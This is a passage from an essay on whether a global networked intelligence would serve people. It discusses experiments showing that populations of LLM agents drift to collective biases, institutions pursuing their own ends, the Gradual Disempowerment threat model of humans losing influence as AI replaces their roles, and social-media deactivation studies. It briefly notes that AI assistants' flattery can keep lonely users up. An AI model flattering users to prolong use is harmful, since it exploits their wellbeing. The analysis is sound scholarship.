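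Limits on how agents connect need less information about individuals. In May 2010 automated trading helped send American share prices plunging, and they largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators then introduced rules that briefly stop trading in a share whose price moves too far within five minutes. A similar limit for payment agents could suspend the warnings between banks when refusals rose too quickly. A published limit that applies to everyone and expires automatically gives its operator little discretion. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and a platform could present a ban on connecting to its competitors as a safety measure.

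Chin and colleagues suggest another limit, which would place heavier demands on the largest firms. International regulators sort the world's most important banks into five groups, require more capital from the more important ones, and leave the top group empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. Obligations for AI companies could similarly increase with the number of essential services that depend on them. Governments would gain some power from this but may be reluctant to use it against firms they regard as national assets.

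Baronchelli proposes dividing the powers among different institutions, as markets do. His test is whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. In the tenant's case, one body might write the limits on refusals, another hold the records, and a court decide who owes her compensation. Divided power is slower, a serious drawback when mistakes double every five minutes. The central bank would therefore need permission to suspend the warnings before justifying its decision, and the suspension would end after a day unless a court extended it.

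## Would it be good for the people in it?

People would need courts, records and emergency powers less if they could rely on a large network to treat them well. They might be able to if the network inherited its members' values, or if it needed people and so had to look after them. Billions of people also keep using existing networks, which suggests they benefit. Inherited values would give a network good aims, but need and continued use are evidence only of its effects, since a farmer may feed a horse well just to get the field ploughed.

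### Do members pass on their values?

Heylighen's prediction of an omnibenevolent network depends on values carrying over from the members to the whole, much as Heylighen expects them to carry over from human text to language models. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used a naming game to test whether groups of AI agents keep to their members' preferences. Baronchelli later used the same game to argue against testing models one at a time.

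Each group had 24 agents, all using the same language model. A program repeatedly picked two of them at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. An agent could look back at its last five rounds, but its instructions did not mention a group.

Groups settled on a single letter with all four models, and with three of them this took only about 15 rounds. Some letters won far more often than others, which chance alone would not explain, and the favourites varied from model to model. Yet agents running on two of the models, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had shown no significant preference among the ten letters in their first choices.

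The researchers traced the effect in a version with just two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first moves, agents on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with a coin toss. On the second move they nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched if it hadn't, and their choices still balanced out. By the third move, 56.3% chose M. Much of the difference came from agents that had failed twice:

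| First two rounds | Chance of going back to the first letter |
|---|---|
| Chose M and met Q, then chose Q and met M | 84.8% |
| Chose Q and met M, then chose M and met Q | 45.1% |

These histories are mirror images, so an agent that treated the letters alike would go back equally often in both. Once M had a small lead, agents met it more often and it matched more often, so the whole group tended to move to M.

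So the single agents did have a bias, but testing their first choice could not reveal it. Each round has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five rounds can have 1,365 different memories (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024). In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how four models chose with every possible memory, and used the records to simulate much larger groups. With records this complete, a researcher can predict what a group will do from what one agent would do, but nobody has such records for a person.

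They also replaced the letters with pairs of words that carry social meaning. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet the share of runs that "African" won rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew.

The result can depend on who talks to whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) let agents play only with their neighbours in a network. This rarely changed the winner. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs under all conditions. GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he" was one of the two exceptions. Among 100,000 agents, "she" won every time when any agent could meet any other, but "he" won every time when each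 agent had four fixed neighbours.

A few members can also decide for the rest. Flint Ashery and colleagues took groups that had already agreed on a word and added agents that always used the losing one. Converting a group took between 2% and 67% of its members, depending on the model and the word. When Passaro and colleagues gave some agents far more connections than others, it typically took 3% if the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions and 35% if they held the worst. So if a network has a few very well-connected members, its values might come mainly from them, and not from its millions of users as Heylighen expects.

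Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training text and played it as described there. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that every model they questioned identified the game as one against a single partner. The best strategy against one partner is to stick with the first letter that matches, but if all the agents had done that, different pairs would have settled on different letters. The objection matters less than it may seem for the question of inherited values, because knowing the rules of a naming game gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q.

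A more serious limit is that these conventions are not values. Agents that match on the word "gay" express no opinion about gay people. Each group also ran on a single model, several of those models now have more capable successors, and no people took part. The experiments show that a group's preferences can differ from those its members reveal when tested alone. We can't infer from them how often a network of people and machines would drift from its members' values, or whether the drift would be for the worse.

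Even a networked intelligence that perfectly inherited its members' values might not be kind. Peter Russell, who coined the phrase "global brain", warned that such a brain could become insane if its members cared mainly about money and their own importance.

### Institutions with ends of their own

Global-brain theorists expect people to benefit because people are already here and can select the technologies that serve them. Marta Lenartowicz, a researcher at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, replies in *Creatures of the semiosphere* (2017) that people are not the only ones selecting. She argues that social systems such as states and companies can become intelligent agents in their own right, and thinks that they, rather than individual people, may be the most advanced intelligence now on Earth. In an invented example, a hospital's patients might prefer software that keeps them healthy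 at home, while the hospital makes more money from software that fills beds. If the hospital does the buying, software companies will write software that fills beds.

Her theory comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a social system consists of communications, not people. Lenartowicz, Weinbaum and Braathen (2016), in *Social systems*, apply it to NASA. They begin with "A-OK full go", a phrase the astronaut Alan Shepard used at his launch in 1961 that people have repeated and reinterpreted ever since. On this account, thoughts that people never express stay outside the organisation. An engineer's private doubt about a launch can't affect NASA until she voices it, and then its effect depends on how others understand it.

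This usefully explains how an institution could fail to inherit its members' values even if none of them betrayed those values. Everyone in an office may think a form is pointless and still fill it in, because the next department will ask for it. The explanation is less persuasive as proof that institutions have ends of their own, since a phrase can stay in use after its speaker dies without pursuing anything. But Lenartowicz doesn't need the whole theory, because List's test already counts many firms and states as agents, and those institutions buy most of the technology. How badly their ends conflict with people's is a separate question, since a fire brigade that fights hard for its budget may still put out fires.

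In *The Human Takeover*, Lenartowicz, Weinbaum, Heylighen and two colleagues (2018) draw a hopeful conclusion from the same theory. They argue that social systems can control people because people's lives depend on keeping up a consistent social role. They say people should ask how AI could help them finally govern the human world themselves, instead of worrying that AI will come to govern it. However, states and companies pay for most AI, so they would have to supply the means of weakening their own control over people.

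### A body and its cells

A network that didn't share people's values might still look after them because it couldn't run without them. Haff makes a similar argument in his rule of provision, although under that rule the technosphere can compel people to do their work as well as equip them for it.

The human body shows how belonging to a large network can both benefit and constrain its members. Blood brings food and oxygen to trillions of cells that could not survive alone, but those cells live under strict limits. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the Tree of Life*, describe five kinds of cooperation that hold a body together. Cells restrain their own growth, die when the body requires it, divide the work, share resources and maintain their common surroundings. Cancer cells break these rules, and the body has ways to stop them. A damaged cell can detect the damage and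 destroy itself, and immune cells kill many of those that don't.

Healthy cells die for the body too. A human embryo's hands start out like paddles, and the fingers separate because the cells between them die. In parts of the developing nervous system, about half the neurons die because they don't get enough of the chemical signals that would keep them alive. By a common estimate, an adult loses more than 50 billion cells a day to controlled cell death.

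A body needs liver cells, but it doesn't need any particular one. Similarly, an economy that can't do without nurses may still treat each nurse as replaceable. Being needed therefore protects a type of part much better than an individual part, which is protected only as far as it is hard to replace.

People differ from cells in an important way. Nearly all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, so a skin cell that dies for the body helps copies of its own genes to survive. People aren't clones, so natural selection hasn't prepared them to be sacrificed in this way, and unlike cells, they can object to it. Schneider notes that people give up some freedoms when they form communities, but they usually expect something in return. The example of the body disproves the claim that a whole always cares for each part it needs, but it doesn't show that a network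 of people would treat them as a body treats its cells.

### When people cost more than they contribute

People also lose the protection of being needed if the need ends. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting out a government or refusing a product, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to carry it on. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, institutions lose a large part of their reason to keep people healthy, educated and content. This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI system rebelling, if each company or ministry keeps choosing the cheaper and better option.

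Suppose it costs 20 a year to feed, house, educate and treat one person, and that the person's work adds 60 to what the economy produces. An institution that cared only about output would gladly pay:

60 − 20 = 40.

AI then does most jobs better, and the same person's contribution falls to 5:

5 − 20 = −15.

The institution would lose by supporting people once their contribution fell below 20. It might still pay something to keep the remaining work going, but never more than 5, a quarter of what a person needs. Earlier, it might also have paid for extra schooling because a better-educated worker produced more, but that motive would disappear too.

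Draught horses went through something similar. They were well fed while they were useful, but as tractors and lorries replaced them, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

Unlike horses, people can own property and vote. Critics of the disempowerment argument have answered that ownership, votes and law can bind a system that no longer needs anyone's labour. Pensioners and severely disabled people often contribute less to production than they cost, and many countries support them anyway. If the machines in the example produce 100 per person, people who own shares in them can live on the dividends, and voters can tax the rest. Supporting a person would cost a net 15 out of 100, or 15 out of 1,000 if output grew tenfold while upkeep stayed the same.

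Kulveit and colleagues think these protections depend partly on the need for people, which is disappearing. A property right is worth little unless courts and police enforce it, and until now people have staffed both. Governments have also had to consider what would happen if workers went on strike or soldiers refused to fire. The different systems can also weaken together. A company that earns money without workers can spend some of it on changing the law, which may make it easier still to do without them. Pensioners are an imperfect counterexample, since they have working children who vote and who expect to grow old themselves.

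States that depend on oil offer some evidence. Many of them collect little tax from their citizens, and political scientists have long argued that this makes their governments less answerable. But Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. It had secure elections and courts before it found oil, and the state put much of the income into a public fund. Norway's example supports the critics only if people establish strong claims while they still have bargaining power. Norway also still needs its citizens to work, so it doesn't show what happens when nearly all human labour has lost its value.

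Other replies concern who would hold power. One is that people will have capable AI systems of their own, which could read a long bill overnight and explain what they would lose if it passed. That would help, provided the systems served their users and not the companies that supply them. Some critics also expect power to pass to the few people who own the machines, not to a system that nobody controls. Everyone else would then depend on the owners' generosity.

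Lenartowicz (2015), in *Mere Impediments*, starts from the same decline in need but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. She argues that institutions constrained people so heavily because, until recently, human minds were the most reliable means of keeping institutions going. The surest way to secure a person's mind was to own the person completely and forbid them to leave. But texts, symbols and music also helped to sustain institutions, and each major advance in these media gave people a chance to become freer. A social class held people from birth to death, whereas a factory could rely on contracts and written procedures, so it did not claim its workers' whole lives. Now a website can sustain a movement if people visit occasionally and leave a trace for others. She thinks this gives people a chance of more individual freedom than they have ever had.

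Both arguments can be right, because an institution that needs people has reason both to provide for them and to stop them leaving. A government that fights its wars with drones doesn't need to conscript young men, but it also has less reason to keep them healthy. If an institution no longer needed people, those with savings or a secure legal claim to an income would mainly notice the freedom. Those with neither would also be free, but they would have no secure means of support.

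### What happened when people left Facebook

People can perhaps judge the network by how it affects them, without a theory about its motives. Billions of people return to the same networks every day, and economists usually take a free choice as a sign that the chooser benefits. Randomised experiments can test this inference by paying some users to stop and comparing them with those who continue.

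Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited about 2,700 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. They took the users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for about $100 or less, and compared those who did with those who didn't. Deactivation freed an average of an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television alone and some with friends and family. Those who deactivated knew less about the news, became less politically polarised and reported being slightly happier. After the four weeks, they also used Facebook less than the comparison group.

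Much larger experiments, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, followed before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report the emotional results in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. In each experiment, one group stayed off the platform for six weeks, and the comparison group stayed off for only the first week. The table gives the improvements in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The last column shows what each improvement would mean for a person who starts in the middle, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

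| Platform and year | Time away | Improvement | New position among 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | 0.09 | 54th |
| Facebook, 2020 | 6 weeks | 0.060 | 52nd |
| Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks | 0.041 | 52nd |

These effects are small, and the survey questions were not exactly the same in both years. The effects are also averages, so some people probably felt worse without the platform. An exploratory analysis of the 2020 data suggested that the Facebook effect came mostly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. Participants knew whether they had deactivated their accounts, which may have influenced their answers.

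Still, stopping made people happier on average, so their daily use did not show that the platform made them happier. They may have had other good reasons to stay, such as the news they missed when they left. But some of their use was probably not a considered choice. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimates, from an experiment on smartphone use, that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on social media. Schneider points out that platforms show people emotional material because it makes each visit longer and brings them back sooner. When a company can increase use in this way, use is weaker evidence of benefit.

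These experiments removed one person at a time while their friends stayed, so they can't show how people would feel if everyone left. People might feel much better if they were staying on the platform only because others did, or worse if it kept a scattered family in touch.

The results also don't carry over to every kind of network. Facebook earns its money from attention, and a person who gives it up can still eat, work and see a doctor. Losing access to the electricity grid or the payment system for six weeks would be unlikely to improve people's mood. AI assistants probably fall between these cases, since they can save hours of dull work, but their flattery can also keep a lonely user up all night. They need their own experiments, preferably longer than six weeks.

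No experiment can show whether the worldwide system as a whole is good for people, because there is no second world to compare it with. But average life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, which would be hard to explain without modern farming, medicine and trade. So people are very likely better off with a global technological system than with none. They could still be worse off than they would be under a better-run one, and the system could stop improving their lives in the future.

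### Would kindness be enough?

Even if a network had kind aims and good effects, the philosopher Philip Pettit, who developed the account of group agency with List, would still object to people living at its mercy. In *Republicanism* (1997) he calls this *domination*. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to take the other's interests into account. A slave with a gentle master may never be beaten or even refused a request, but the master could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave has to study his moods and keep him friendly.

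If only people's welfare matters, power that nobody uses does no harm in itself. Someone with good food, company and medicine would be no better off just because no one could take them away. A person who holds this view can still condemn slavery, because real masters were rarely gentle and living in fear is suffering. But they would have to say that a perfectly kind master did not wrong his slaves by owning them, as long as they never worried.

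In practice the two views often recommend the same thing, because kindness may not last. If a network has a 99% chance of staying kind each year, the chance that it stays kind for 50 years is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

A person who cares only about welfare should therefore want some means of correcting it, as insurance against the other 39%. The disagreement matters in practice when the means of correction does a lot of harm. For example, a network might allocate hospital beds extremely well, while an appeals process that lets patients challenge its decisions causes ten deaths a year through delay. If only welfare counts, people should abolish the appeals process unless it prevents at least as much harm as it causes. On Pettit's view, there is a reason to accept some of these deaths, because without appeals every patient would depend on the network's goodwill. It is fair to object that his view doesn't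 specify how many lives that independence is worth.

Thomas Simpson (2017) raises a different objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. Any large enough group of citizens could band together and overpower any one person, so nobody can be free by Pettit's definition. A defender can reply that strangers who might combine are not yet an agent with the power to interfere. Pettit does hold that only an agent, such as a person, company or state, can dominate, and that a mere system or network can't.

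If he is right, it matters a great deal whether a large network is an agent. People who depended on one that wasn't would be vulnerable, like farmers who depend on the rain, but nobody would dominate them unless somebody could redirect the network. A delivery company that can rewrite its couriers' pay formula whenever it likes dominates them, even if it has never cut anyone's pay and the network it belongs to isn't an agent.
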